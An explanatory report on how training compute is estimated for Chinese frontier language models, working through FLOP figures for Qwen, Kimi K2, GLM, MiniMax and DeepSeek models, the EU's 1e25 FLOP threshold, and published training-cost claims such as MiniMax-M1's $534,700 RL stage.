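# Training compute estimates for Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, GLM and other Chinese frontier models

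## How training compute is estimated

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Researchers write the totals in powers of ten, so 1e24 FLOP is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. FLOP/s is a measure of a chip's speed. Few developers publish the total for their models, but Chinese companies, including Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM), MiniMax and DeepSeek, often publish the two numbers an outsider needs to calculate it, while most American companies do not.

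*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, notes that models trained on more compute tend to be more capable and that compute also tracks what a developer spent. Compute estimates therefore give a rough way to compare companies and countries. The EU's AI Act also presumes that a model trained on more than 1e25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI after its release, describes that threshold as still in force. Regulators mostly rely on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical check on reported compute in any of the jurisdictions it compared.

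Most outside estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, the database has a compute figure for only 1,429 of 3,731 models.

### Counting the operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are small units such as word fragments. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it based on its scores.

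Many large Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. For example, a model might have 10 billion parameters that every token uses, plus 396 experts of 2.5 billion parameters each, for a total of 1 trillion. If each token passes through 8 experts, only 30 billion parameters are active for each token, and these determine the amount of arithmetic.

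To process one token, a chip multiplies each active parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, and it completes the forward pass, in which the model turns its input into a prediction. The backward pass then traces the error in that prediction back through the layers. For each layer the chip has to work out how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each of those jobs costs about as much as the forward pass did, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, so the backward pass takes about four operations per parameter. Changing the parameters themselves adds little, because developers usually do it once for a large batch of tokens. Two plus four gives the standard rule:

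training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) estimates training compute at about six floating-point operations per parameter per training token. This is still a common convention, and *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses it to compare models.

If the imaginary model trains on 10 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.8e24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 6e25, which is 33 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. The mistake is easy to make because the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers under the AI Act define the parameter term as the *total* number of parameters. The guidelines state the formula for dense models, in which every token uses every parameter. Developers of MoE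 models have to substitute the active count themselves, as *Thomson* (2026) does when reporting compute for one under those guidelines. The active count can also vary with the input. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 activates between 33 and 56 billion parameters, so *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) had to use an average.

### What the rule leaves out

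In principle, the largest omission is attention, which relates each token to the ones before it and takes more compute as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues estimated the compute for a forward pass as 2N + 2 × layers × text length × width, where N is the parameter count and width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. They dropped the second term because their texts were short.

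Suppose the imaginary model has 60 layers and a width of 7,000. On texts of 4,000 tokens, attention adds under 6% to the compute of the forward pass. At 128,000 tokens, attention would take nearly 1.8 times as much compute as all the parameter arithmetic, unless the developer had used a sparse design, which computes attention over only part of the text for each token. The simple rule still works because developers have usually kept very long texts to a small share of training. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, where that share was about 5%, Erben and colleagues found that a detailed count was only about 6% above the simple one. They advise using a finer formula if training moves mainly to texts above 100,000 tokens.

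Vocabulary size also matters in small models, because the model must score every possible next token. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) derives correction terms for text length and vocabulary size, and both terms become a smaller share of total compute as the parameter count rises.

MoE models also need some arithmetic for routing, which picks the experts, and the chips training them spend time passing tokens to one another. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, warns that such overheads are not negligible. Most of this overhead is lost time and adds few operations, so it makes a run slower and more expensive without making the FLOP count wrong.

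Recomputation, by contrast, does make the chips perform extra arithmetic. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. Recomputing all of them would add roughly one more forward pass, so the hardware would perform eight operations per parameter instead of the rule's six. Estimates conventionally leave out the extra two, and the European Commission explicitly exempts them.

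RL is the omission most likely to matter for recent models. Generating an attempt at a task takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and training on the attempt takes the usual six more. A published pre-training token count includes none of this. For the imaginary model, generating a trillion tokens of attempts would take 6e22 FLOP, about 3% of its pre-training compute. Developers seldom disclose how many tokens they generated, so an outsider cannot tell whether RL added 3% or 50%. *Limite 1B* excludes its own RL stage from its compute figure, which it calls "an estimate, not a measured total."

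The European Commission also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, provided the data are not public. If a developer generates 100 samples with a model and keeps the best 10 for training, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes failed experiments and the training of a larger model from which the new one learned. An outside estimate that multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens therefore covers less than the EU's legal total, and possibly much less for a model trained on synthetic data.

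### Working from the hardware

When a developer says how long its chips ran, an outsider can come at the total from the other side:

training compute ≈ GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × MFU

A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, and the factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds. MFU, model FLOP utilization, is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. The H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, has a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP/s, so one million H800 hours at an MFU of 30% comes to about 1.1e24 FLOP. At that rate, the imaginary model would need about 1.7 million H800 hours.

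Real runs fall well short of peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory, results from other chips, or earlier calculations to finish. MFU is the weak point of the method, since Epoch AI's database has a figure for just 63 models and estimates for other models must assume one. Epoch AI's methods page, *Estimation*, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs; Erben and colleagues give 20–60%. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for pre-training at MiniMax and Zhipu, because the H800 matches the H100's peak speed but has worse memory and interconnect bandwidth. That range alone moves the estimate in the million-hour example between 5.3e23 and 1.2e24 FLOP.

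A careful developer can also get an estimate wrong. *Thomson* reports that the utilization measured on a small model implied 2.2 times as much compute for the large model as assuming a flat 30% utilization would have.

Utilization is even lower in RL, because generating text leaves chips idle more of the time. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. Across both ranges, a million H800 hours of RL could represent between 3.6e22 and 7.1e23 FLOP, a twentyfold spread.

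The estimator must also use the chip's peak speed for the number format the model was trained in, because chips run faster on less precise numbers. For models trained in the 8-bit format FP8, Denain and Wu raise the H800's peak to 1.513e15 FLOP/s. A wrong guess about the format puts the estimate off by a factor of two. Some developers also report *hardware* utilization, which includes recomputed operations, and using it as MFU inflates the estimate.

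When outsiders have the inputs for both methods, the two estimates tend to agree. For Llama 2-70B, Epoch AI estimates 7.7e23 FLOP from GPU-hours and 8.4e23 from parameters and tokens. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, even with some inputs guessed. They recommend the hardware method for regulators because developers guard their architectures and datasets more closely than their chip logs. Epoch AI prefers to count operations, which doesn't require guessing utilization. Counting operations is usually more practical for Chinese models with published weights, since outsiders can see the parameter count but not the chip logs.

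### Inferring compute from test scores

When a developer publishes neither token counts nor GPU-hours, the remaining method is benchmark imputation, which means guessing a model's compute from its test scores. Epoch AI used it in a search for models above 1e25 FLOP. It collected scores on tests such as MMLU and GPQA for models of known compute and fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each test. For a model whose compute was undisclosed, it used each curve to find the compute that would normally produce the model's score, then took the median across tests. It could combine this estimate with any information it had about the developer's chips.

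Epoch AI checked the procedure by leaving out one model of known compute at a time and estimating it from the others. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The procedure estimated Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5e25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9e24, which is below it. It estimated DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6e24 when the true figure was 1.0e24. The estimate for Qwen2, the other Chinese model named, was also too high, but by no more than about 15%.

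Three models are a small sample, but an overestimate would be expected whenever a model uses compute more efficiently than the models used to fit the curve. The curve converts a score into the compute those models needed to reach it, so it counts gains from better data or a better architecture as extra compute. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting the curve only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. For the same reason, it declined to impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models and had probably benefited from newer methods.

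Imputation can also underestimate compute. It gave 6.4e25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but even the low end of Epoch AI's ranges for the model's cluster size and training time implies about 9e25 FLOP at 30% MFU.

The method fails for reasoning models. RL trains these models to work through a problem at length before answering, which raises their scores with little extra training compute, and they also use more compute on each answer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly estimates, from limited data, that the new post-training gives the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. If the imaginary model had received this post-training, a curve fitted to older models would put its training compute at about 1.8e25 instead of 1.8e24. Epoch AI therefore does not impute compute for reasoning models, which make up much of what developers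 now release. It also warns against using imputed figures to study how scores depend on compute, because the imputation already assumes that dependence.

### How sure the database is

Epoch AI labels each entry by the width of its 90% interval, which extends a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative". It bases the label on whichever is least certain of compute, parameters and dataset size.

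These bands are wide enough that a Confident estimate of 1.8e24 FLOP could represent a true value anywhere from 6e23 to 5.4e24, and a Speculative estimate of the same size could represent one on either side of the EU's threshold. An entry counts as Confident if the developer reported the details or if they can be inferred without guesswork. A missing utilization figure alone does not disqualify it, but an unstated number format can lower it to Likely. Speculative entries rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for undisclosed details, or on secondhand reports, as with GPT-4.

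Epoch AI updates its entries as evidence comes in. It searches for new models every week and invites corrections by email, and its *Data on AI Models* (2025) describes the downloadable file as updated daily. Two people who cite different numbers for the same model may therefore have downloaded the file in different months. Some figures are provisional when published, such as the one for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which Epoch AI published while the model was still in training. The methods have changed less. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a revision of the guidance on estimating compute in June 2024, when the labels also became 90% intervals. Its last entry, from July 2025, extends the documentation to every model in the database but does not change how compute is estimated.

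## Pre-training compute of models with published token counts

For many large Chinese models, the developer has published both the active parameters and the training tokens, so anyone can apply the rule. The resulting estimates cover only pre-training. Most of these models have open weights, so anyone can download and count the parameters, but outsiders cannot verify the token count and must rely on the developer's figure.

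### Kimi K2 as a worked example

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on the model, gives 1.04 trillion total parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training. It rounds the active parameters to 32 billion in the text and has 32.6 billion in a table of the architecture. With the more exact count, the rule gives:

6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion = 3.03e24 FLOP

The rounded count gives 2.98e24, so the answer is about 3.0e24 either way.

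Including attention would raise the total for K2 by between 5% and 6%, to 3.2e24 operations, if the training texts were 4,096 tokens long, a common length for pre-training. K2 has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, so at that length the attention term from Kaplan and colleagues comes to 3.6 billion operations per token in the forward pass, compared with 65 billion for the parameters.

Moonshot trained K2 on H800 chips. At an assumed MFU of 30%, 3.0e24 FLOP would take about 2.8 million H800-hours.

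Some of the 15.5 trillion tokens are text that Moonshot had a language model reword, so that K2 could train on the same facts in new wording instead of repeating the originals. In a test on an early version of K2, training once on each of ten rewordings led to 28.9% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, compared with 23.8% for ten passes over the original text. The rule includes the compute for training on this text but not for generating it. If the rewriting model was no larger than K2, generating a token took at most about a third as much compute as training on it, not counting the compute for processing the source text or generating any drafts Moonshot rejected.

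### The estimates

The table applies the same calculation to 14 models. For six of them, the last column adds Epoch AI's own figure and confidence label.

| Model | Date | Total / active parameters | Tokens (trillions) | Calculated FLOP | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sep 2024 | 72B / 72B | 18 | 7.8e24 | 7.8e24, Confident |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 671B / 37B | 14.8 | 3.3e24 | 3.4e24, Confident |
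| MiniMax-Text-01 | Jan 2025 | 456B / 45.9B | 11.8 | 3.2e24 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 671B / 37B | 14.8, then RL | 3.3e24 before RL | 4.0e24, Confident |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Apr 2025 | 235B / 22B | 36 | 4.8e24 | 4.8e24, Likely |
| MiniMax-M1's base | Jun 2025 | 456B / 45.9B | 11.8 + 7.5 | 5.3e24 | – |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 1.04T / 32.6B | 15.5 | 3.0e24 | – |
| GLM-4.5 | Aug 2025 | 355B / 32B | 23 | 4.4e24 | 4.4e24, Confident |
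| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 1.04T / 32.6B | 15.5, then post-training | 3.0e24 before post-training | 4.2e24, Likely |
| Kimi K2.5 | Feb 2026 | 1.04T / 32.6B | 15.5 + 15.7 | 6.1e24 | – |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 744B / 40B | 28.5 | 6.8e24 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Jun 2026 | 284B / 13B | 32 | 2.5e24 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Jun 2026 | 1.6T / 49B | 33 | 9.7e24 | – |
| LongCat 2.0 | 2026 | 1.6T / about 48B | over 35 | at least 1.0e25 | – |

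The last two columns differ by at most a few percent for every model except the two reasoning models, R1 and K2 Thinking. Attention compute could account for the small gap on DeepSeek-V3. Rounding the parameter count would explain why Epoch AI's other figure for Qwen2.5-72B is 7.9e24. The agreement confirms only the arithmetic, because Epoch AI also uses published parameter and token counts where it can. If a developer had misstated its token count, both columns would be wrong by the same factor.

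*MiniMax-01* (2025) describes the training of MiniMax-Text-01 in stages: 7.2 trillion tokens at one learning rate, 3.2 trillion at a lower rate, 1 trillion while the rate fell towards zero, and 358 billion on longer texts, for a total of 11.8 trillion. The wording could also mean that the 1 trillion is part of the 3.2 trillion, which would lower the compute estimate from 3.2e24 to 3.0e24 FLOP.

MiniMax trained this model on texts of up to a million tokens, but ordinary attention in the long-text stages adds only about 1% to the model's total compute. Only ten layers, one in eight, use ordinary attention, which at that length would normally take far more compute than the parameter arithmetic. The others use linear attention, whose compute per token does not grow with the length of the text.

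Zhipu's *GLM-4.5* (2025) leaves the output layer out of its parameter count, although that layer uses compute on every token, so the total is slightly above 4.4e24. *GLM-5* (2026) mentions both 27 trillion and 28.5 trillion tokens. The smaller number is the main pre-training corpus. The rule should use the larger one, which includes mid-training, a later stage that lengthened the training texts from 4,000 tokens to 200,000. Attention probably adds proportionally more compute here than for the other models. If it took twice as much compute as the parameters did during mid-training, GLM-5's total would rise by about a tenth, to 7.6e24.

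The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 3% below the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP. Counting the compute for either attention or post-training could close that gap. For post-training, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company used fine-tuning and RL to train separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. DeepSeek-V4-Pro therefore probably passed 1e25 FLOP, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm it.

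Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is also at the threshold. Its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, reports an average of about 48 billion active parameters and more than 35 trillion tokens, which implies at least 1.0e25 FLOP. Using the model's minimum of 33 billion active parameters would give 6.9e24, and using its maximum of 56 billion would give 1.2e25. Meituan trained the model on specialised AI chips, which it calls an alternative hardware platform, and reports "millions of accelerator-hours". A run of 1.0e25 FLOP would take 9.4 million H800-hours at 30% MFU, so the claim is plausible but too vague to serve as a second estimate.

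### Adding continued training without counting a base twice

Developers often make a new model by training an old one further, and estimates can then omit some of the compute or count it twice. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that MiniMax trained MiniMax-Text-01 on another 7.5 trillion tokens before starting RL. This extra training took 2.1e24 FLOP. Adding the 3.2e24 FLOP used to pre-train MiniMax-Text-01 gives M1 a total of 5.3e24 FLOP before RL.

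Moonshot did the same on a larger scale. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that the company trained a copy of K2 from near the end of its pre-training on 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images, then on 700 billion tokens of longer material. This second round took 3.1e24 FLOP, slightly more than the first, which brings the total to 6.1e24. Counting only the 15 trillion tokens would give 2.9e24 and miss about half of the compute. The total is a little high because the copy had not quite finished K2's 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot also trained the model's image-processing component on about a trillion tokens, alongside a small language model with 3 billion active parameters. That stage probably took around 2e22 FLOP, too little to change the total.

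A single model's training compute includes every stage from random initialization to release. An estimate of the total compute a company used to train a family of models should count each stage only once, even if several models were built on it. Adding the totals for K2 (3.0e24 FLOP), K2 Thinking (4.2e24) and K2.5 (6.1e24) gives 13.3e24, but this counts K2's pre-training three times. Counting it once and adding the extra training for K2 Thinking (1.2e24) and K2.5 (3.1e24) gives 7.3e24. Similarly, Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP does not count separate releases built on the same large model.

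The 1.2e24 for K2 Thinking is the least certain number in that sum. It is the difference between Epoch AI's figure for K2 Thinking and the calculated figure for K2, and Epoch AI's table does not break down its total. K2 Thinking is K2 with further training to reason at length, so the difference is presumably an allowance for post-training. If all of it were RL, at eight operations per active parameter per token, it would correspond to about 4.6 trillion tokens of attempts. The allowance is 40% of K2's pre-training compute. For DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made from V3 mainly through RL, Epoch AI's figures imply 6e23 FLOP, or 18% of V3's pre-training compute. Epoch AI labels its K2 Thinking figure only "Likely", so the 1.2e24 can't be treated as a measurement of Moonshot's RL.

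Epoch AI does not always add an allowance for post-training. It gives the April 2025 Qwen3-235B-A22B and the July 2025 reasoning version the same estimate, 4.8e24 FLOP, which equals the compute for pre-training alone. GLM-4.5 and its update GLM-4.6 also share an estimate, 4.4e24 FLOP. K2 Thinking used about 1.7e24 FLOP less than the Qwen3 reasoning model in pre-training. The gap in the table is only 0.6e24 FLOP because the K2 Thinking figure appears to include post-training and the Qwen3 figure does not.

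Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek-V3.1, an update of V3, at 3.6e24 FLOP, which is 2e23 more than V3. DeepSeek switched to sparse attention for V3.2, and *GLM-5* reports that this took 943.7 billion tokens of further training. At 37 billion active parameters, that is another 2.1e23 FLOP, which would bring the cumulative total to about 3.8e24 before V3.2's post-training. Zhipu made the same switch in GLM-5 with only about 20 billion tokens, or 5e21 FLOP.

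### How sparsity kept the totals down

The 2025 models in the table all lie between 3.0e24 and 5.3e24 FLOP, within a factor of two of DeepSeek-V3. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Pangu Ultra, a dense model from the same year, used 1.1e25 FLOP, about three times as much as V3.

Dense models also account for the high figures from earlier years. Qwen2.5-72B took 7.8e24 FLOP. Its successor, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has more than three times as many total parameters and was trained on twice as many tokens. It took only 4.8e24 FLOP because it has 22 billion active parameters, down from 72 billion. Zhipu's totals fell further. Epoch AI estimates 1.2e25 FLOP for the company's GLM-4, and GLM-4.5, its first MoE model, took little more than a third of that.

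An MoE model can reduce its active parameters without a proportional loss in quality because it can store what it has learned across all its experts, including those it doesn't use for a given token.

*Kimi K2* measures the benefit. The report defines sparsity as the total number of experts divided by the number each token uses. Moonshot trained small models that all sent each token to 8 experts, plus one shared expert that every token used, and varied the total number of experts from 64 to 512. The arithmetic per token stayed the same, but models with more experts made better predictions. To reach the same prediction error, a model with a sparsity of 48 needed less compute than the others by these factors:

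| Sparsity of the other model | Compute it needed, relative to sparsity 48 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.69 times |
| 16 | 1.39 times |
| 32 | 1.15 times |

DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts and uses 8 for each token, a sparsity of 32. Moonshot gave K2 384 experts, a sparsity of 48, which by this measure needs about 13% less compute than a sparsity of 32. The gains from higher sparsity were already shrinking at that level. Moonshot also tested 64 but decided against it because more experts make the system harder to run.

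These experiments used roughly 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP each, and K2 took at least 3,000 times as much, so the savings at full scale are an extrapolation. They also compare MoE models only with one another, whereas Alibaba and Zhipu moved from dense models to MoE. *MiniMax-01* comes closer to that case by comparing a dense model of 7 billion parameters with an MoE model with 2 billion active parameters out of 24 billion, each trained on a trillion tokens. The MoE model needed much less compute to match the dense one on several tests of knowledge and common sense.

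There is some evidence at full scale as well. MiniMax tested its own model against DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, which had used more than twice as much compute as either MoE model:

| Test | Qwen2.5-72B (dense) | DeepSeek-V3 (MoE) | MiniMax-Text-01 (MoE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 10.3 | 24.9 | 23.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0 | 59.1 | 54.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 81.8 | 84.6 | 77.4 |

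The gap is widest in factual recall, where extra capacity to store facts should help most. Qwen2.5-72B beats MiniMax's model in mathematics. The three companies also used different data and post-training, so sparsity alone cannot explain the gap.

Compute rose again in 2026, mostly because developers trained on more tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used nearly three times as much compute as V3, with 2.2 times the tokens and 1.3 times the active parameters. K2.5 was trained on twice as many tokens as K2, with the same number of active parameters. GLM-5's token count and active parameters each grew by about a quarter.

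However, a developer may need less compute than its largest recent model used. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters, excluding auxiliary parts, and lists its active parameters as "8B/16B", compared with 49 billion for V4-Pro. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base model performs about as well as V4-Pro's, which the company attributes partly to better training data. If it trained on the same 32 trillion tokens as V4-Flash, it took between 1.5e24 and 3.1e24 FLOP, at most a third of V4-Pro's compute and no more than DeepSeek-V3 used in 2024.

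## MiniMax-M1's $534,700 and what a training cost leaves out

Developers sometimes publish a dollar cost for training a model, but it may cover much less than the whole run. On 16 June 2025, MiniMax (2025) announced that the "entire reinforcement learning phase" of MiniMax-M1 had used 512 H800 chips for three weeks, which cost $534,700 to rent.

Running 512 chips for 21 days takes 258,048 GPU-hours, so $534,700 works out to $2.07 per GPU-hour. A day more or less would change that rate by about ten cents. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour in their own cost estimates, so MiniMax's price is ordinary.

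At peak speed, the chips could have performed 9.2e23 FLOP in that time. The real number depends on utilization, and Denain and Wu's two ranges for RL together span 1–20%:

| Assumed utilization | Compute of the RL stage | Share of the pre-training compute behind M1 (5.3e24) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2e21 | 0.2% |
| 5% | 4.6e22 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 9.2e22 | 1.7% |
| 20% | 1.8e23 | 3.5% |

At eight operations per active parameter per token, this range corresponds to 25 billion to 500 billion tokens of attempts, compared with 19.3 trillion tokens of pre-training. Even at an impossible 100% utilization, RL would have added only 17% to M1's pre-training compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that post-training added 18% for DeepSeek-R1 and 40% for Kimi K2 Thinking, so either those models had far more RL than M1 or the allowances for post-training are too high.

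### Why the RL stage was cheap

MiniMax gives two reasons for the low cost: lightning attention and a new RL algorithm called CISPO.

Lightning attention, a form of linear attention that M1 inherited from MiniMax-Text-01, keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each new token with every earlier one. This saves little compute in pre-training, where most texts are short, but more in RL, where the model writes very long answers. MiniMax first let M1 write up to 40,000 tokens per attempt, then raised the limit in steps to 80,000.

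*MiniMax-M1* estimates that M1 needs less than half as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 to generate a 64,000-token answer, and about a quarter as much for 100,000 tokens. MiniMax's announcement gives a figure of about 30% for 80,000 tokens. These are theoretical operation counts, not measured running times. M1 should need more compute than R1 for short answers because it has 24% more active parameters.

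CISPO changes how the model learns from its attempts. Generating attempts is slow, so developers generate a large batch and then update the model on it several times. MiniMax used 16 rounds of updates per batch. After the first round, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the attempts. The algorithm corrects for this with a ratio, r, which is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it.

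Earlier algorithms, such as PPO and DeepSeek's GRPO, ignore a token once r has moved too far in the direction that training is pushing it. In early experiments, MiniMax found that this discarded words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which are rare but often mark the point where a line of reasoning changes course. CISPO keeps every token and caps the ratio instead. Each token then contributes this much to the quantity that training tries to increase:

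min(r, 1 + ε) × A × log p

Here p is the token's probability under the current model, and ε sets the cap. A is the number of standard deviations by which the attempt's score differs from the average for attempts at the same problem. CISPO treats the capped ratio as a fixed weight. Suppose one update raises the probability of "Wait" in a successful attempt from 1% to 3%, so r is 3, and the cap is 1.2. GRPO would leave the token out of later updates for as long as r stayed above the cap, while CISPO would continue to use it with a weight of 1.2.

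MiniMax tested CISPO on Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model from Alibaba. CISPO matched the score of DAPO, a rival algorithm from ByteDance, on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition in half as many training steps. The test covered only one model and one benchmark, and M1 has a very different architecture.

MiniMax also describes the final cost as an order of magnitude below what it first expected. Its published comparisons do not fully explain that difference. Halving the steps and cutting the compute per answer to 30% would together reduce compute by a factor of less than seven, and most attempts were shorter than 80,000 tokens, where the model's attention mechanism saves less compute. The original expectation may have been too high.

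### Comparing one stage with a whole run

Two days after the announcement, the Fortune article *China's MiniMax debuts M1 AI model that it says costs 200x less* (Sternlicht, 2025) treated the $534,700 as the cost of training M1. It compared this with estimates of over $100 million for an OpenAI model, named as GPT-4 in the headline and "ChatGPT-4o" in the text. The headline attributes the comparison to MiniMax, but the company's announcement compares M1's compute only with DeepSeek-R1's.

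Dividing $100 million by $534,700 does give nearly 200. But M1 could not have begun RL without the 5.3e24 FLOP of pre-training that came before it. To put a price on that, the hardware formula can run in reverse:

cost ≈ FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

At $2.07 per GPU-hour and an MFU of 15–35%, pre-training would have cost between $9 million and $21 million, or 17 to 39 times as much as the RL stage. If the $100 million for OpenAI's model covers a whole run, M1 was about 5 to 11 times cheaper, rather than 200 times.

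RL makes up a larger share of M1's cost than of its FLOP because it uses the chips less fully, and a rented chip costs the same even when idle. Dollar figures are also less certain than FLOP counts, since they require guesses about utilization and price. Across Denain and Wu's ranges, 1e24 FLOP of pre-training on H800s could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

The $534,700 leaves out other work besides pre-training. Before RL, MiniMax fine-tuned the model on examples of long reasoning. It also had a strong reasoning model attempt candidate mathematics problems ten times each, and kept the nearly 50,000 that were neither too easy nor apparently impossible. The tests of CISPO on Qwen2.5-32B were separate runs. In some experiments, M1's scores did not rise because the software that generated attempts and the software that trained on them calculated slightly different probabilities for the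 same tokens. MiniMax traced this to the output layer and fixed it by using higher-precision numbers there. The price of one full RL run would not normally include the compute used to find such a fault.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million and Kimi K2 Thinking's $4.6 million

DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 covers much more than MiniMax's for M1. DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 counted 2.788 million H800-hours and assumed a rental price of $2 per hour, which gives $5.576 million. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours, extending the context took 119,000 and post-training took only 5,000. The total covers the final training run, and DeepSeek stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments. M1's RL stage alone used about 50 times as many chip-hours as all of V3's post-training.

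The hours are also consistent with the FLOP estimate. Performing 3.3e24 FLOP in 2.664 million hours implies an MFU of 23%, measured against the H800 peak that Denain and Wu use for models trained in FP8.

The figure for Kimi K2 Thinking has much weaker support. In November 2025, CNBC, as quoted by Simon Willison, reported that the model had cost $4.6 million to train, citing a single unnamed source. A few days later, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said on Reddit that the figure "is not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify because "a major part is research and experiments" (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

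Whatever its origin, the reported figure can be checked against K2's compute. DeepSeek's GPU hours and hourly price work out to $1.6 million per 1e24 FLOP of pre-training. At that rate, K2's 3.0e24 FLOP of pre-training would have cost $4.9 million, which is close to the reported figure but would leave none of it for the further training that turned K2 into K2 Thinking.

The $4.6 million might instead be the cost of that further training alone. Epoch AI's estimate implies that the further training took about 1.2e24 FLOP. If it was all RL, it would have cost between $3.4 million and $13.5 million at 5–20% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. Both readings are plausible, but on these assumptions the two stages together would have cost at least $8 million. The reported figure is therefore probably too low for the whole run, unless Moonshot used its chips unusually well or did much less post-training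 than Epoch AI's estimate implies.

### R&D compute at MiniMax and Zhipu

Yang's point about research and experiments applies to every developer, but companies rarely disclose what those cost. MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had to disclose more when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu used their listing documents to estimate how much of each company's R&D compute spending went to final training runs.

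They began with the compute spending each company had reported for a recent twelve-month period. They then listed the models each company released in a twelve-month window starting one quarter later, since a company pays for most of a model's development before its release. For each model, they took Epoch AI's FLOP estimate, or a range where the developer had published too little, and converted it to dollars with the formula above. Where a company had released both a base model and a version built on it, they counted the base only once. To account for uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilization and price. Epoch AI had already made a similar estimate for OpenAI.

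| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Zhipu | Jul 2024 – Jun 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |

M1's $534,700 is less than 0.4% of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute that year. The companies' spending beyond final runs included experiments, synthetic data and models they never released.

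Denain and Wu describe the error bars on all three shares as wide. If utilization and price vary as they assume, those two factors alone give a 90% interval of about a factor of two in either direction, or roughly 6–25% for Zhipu and 11–46% for MiniMax. Within those ranges, final runs would still account for less than half of the spending at both companies.

MiniMax's share is also uncertain because the company has not published the training compute for Hailuo 02, its video model. Denain and Wu put the model's cost at $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. They say this is about 40% of the company's total for final runs, but it is more than half of the $32 million that their headline share implies. They find the estimate reasonable partly because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025.

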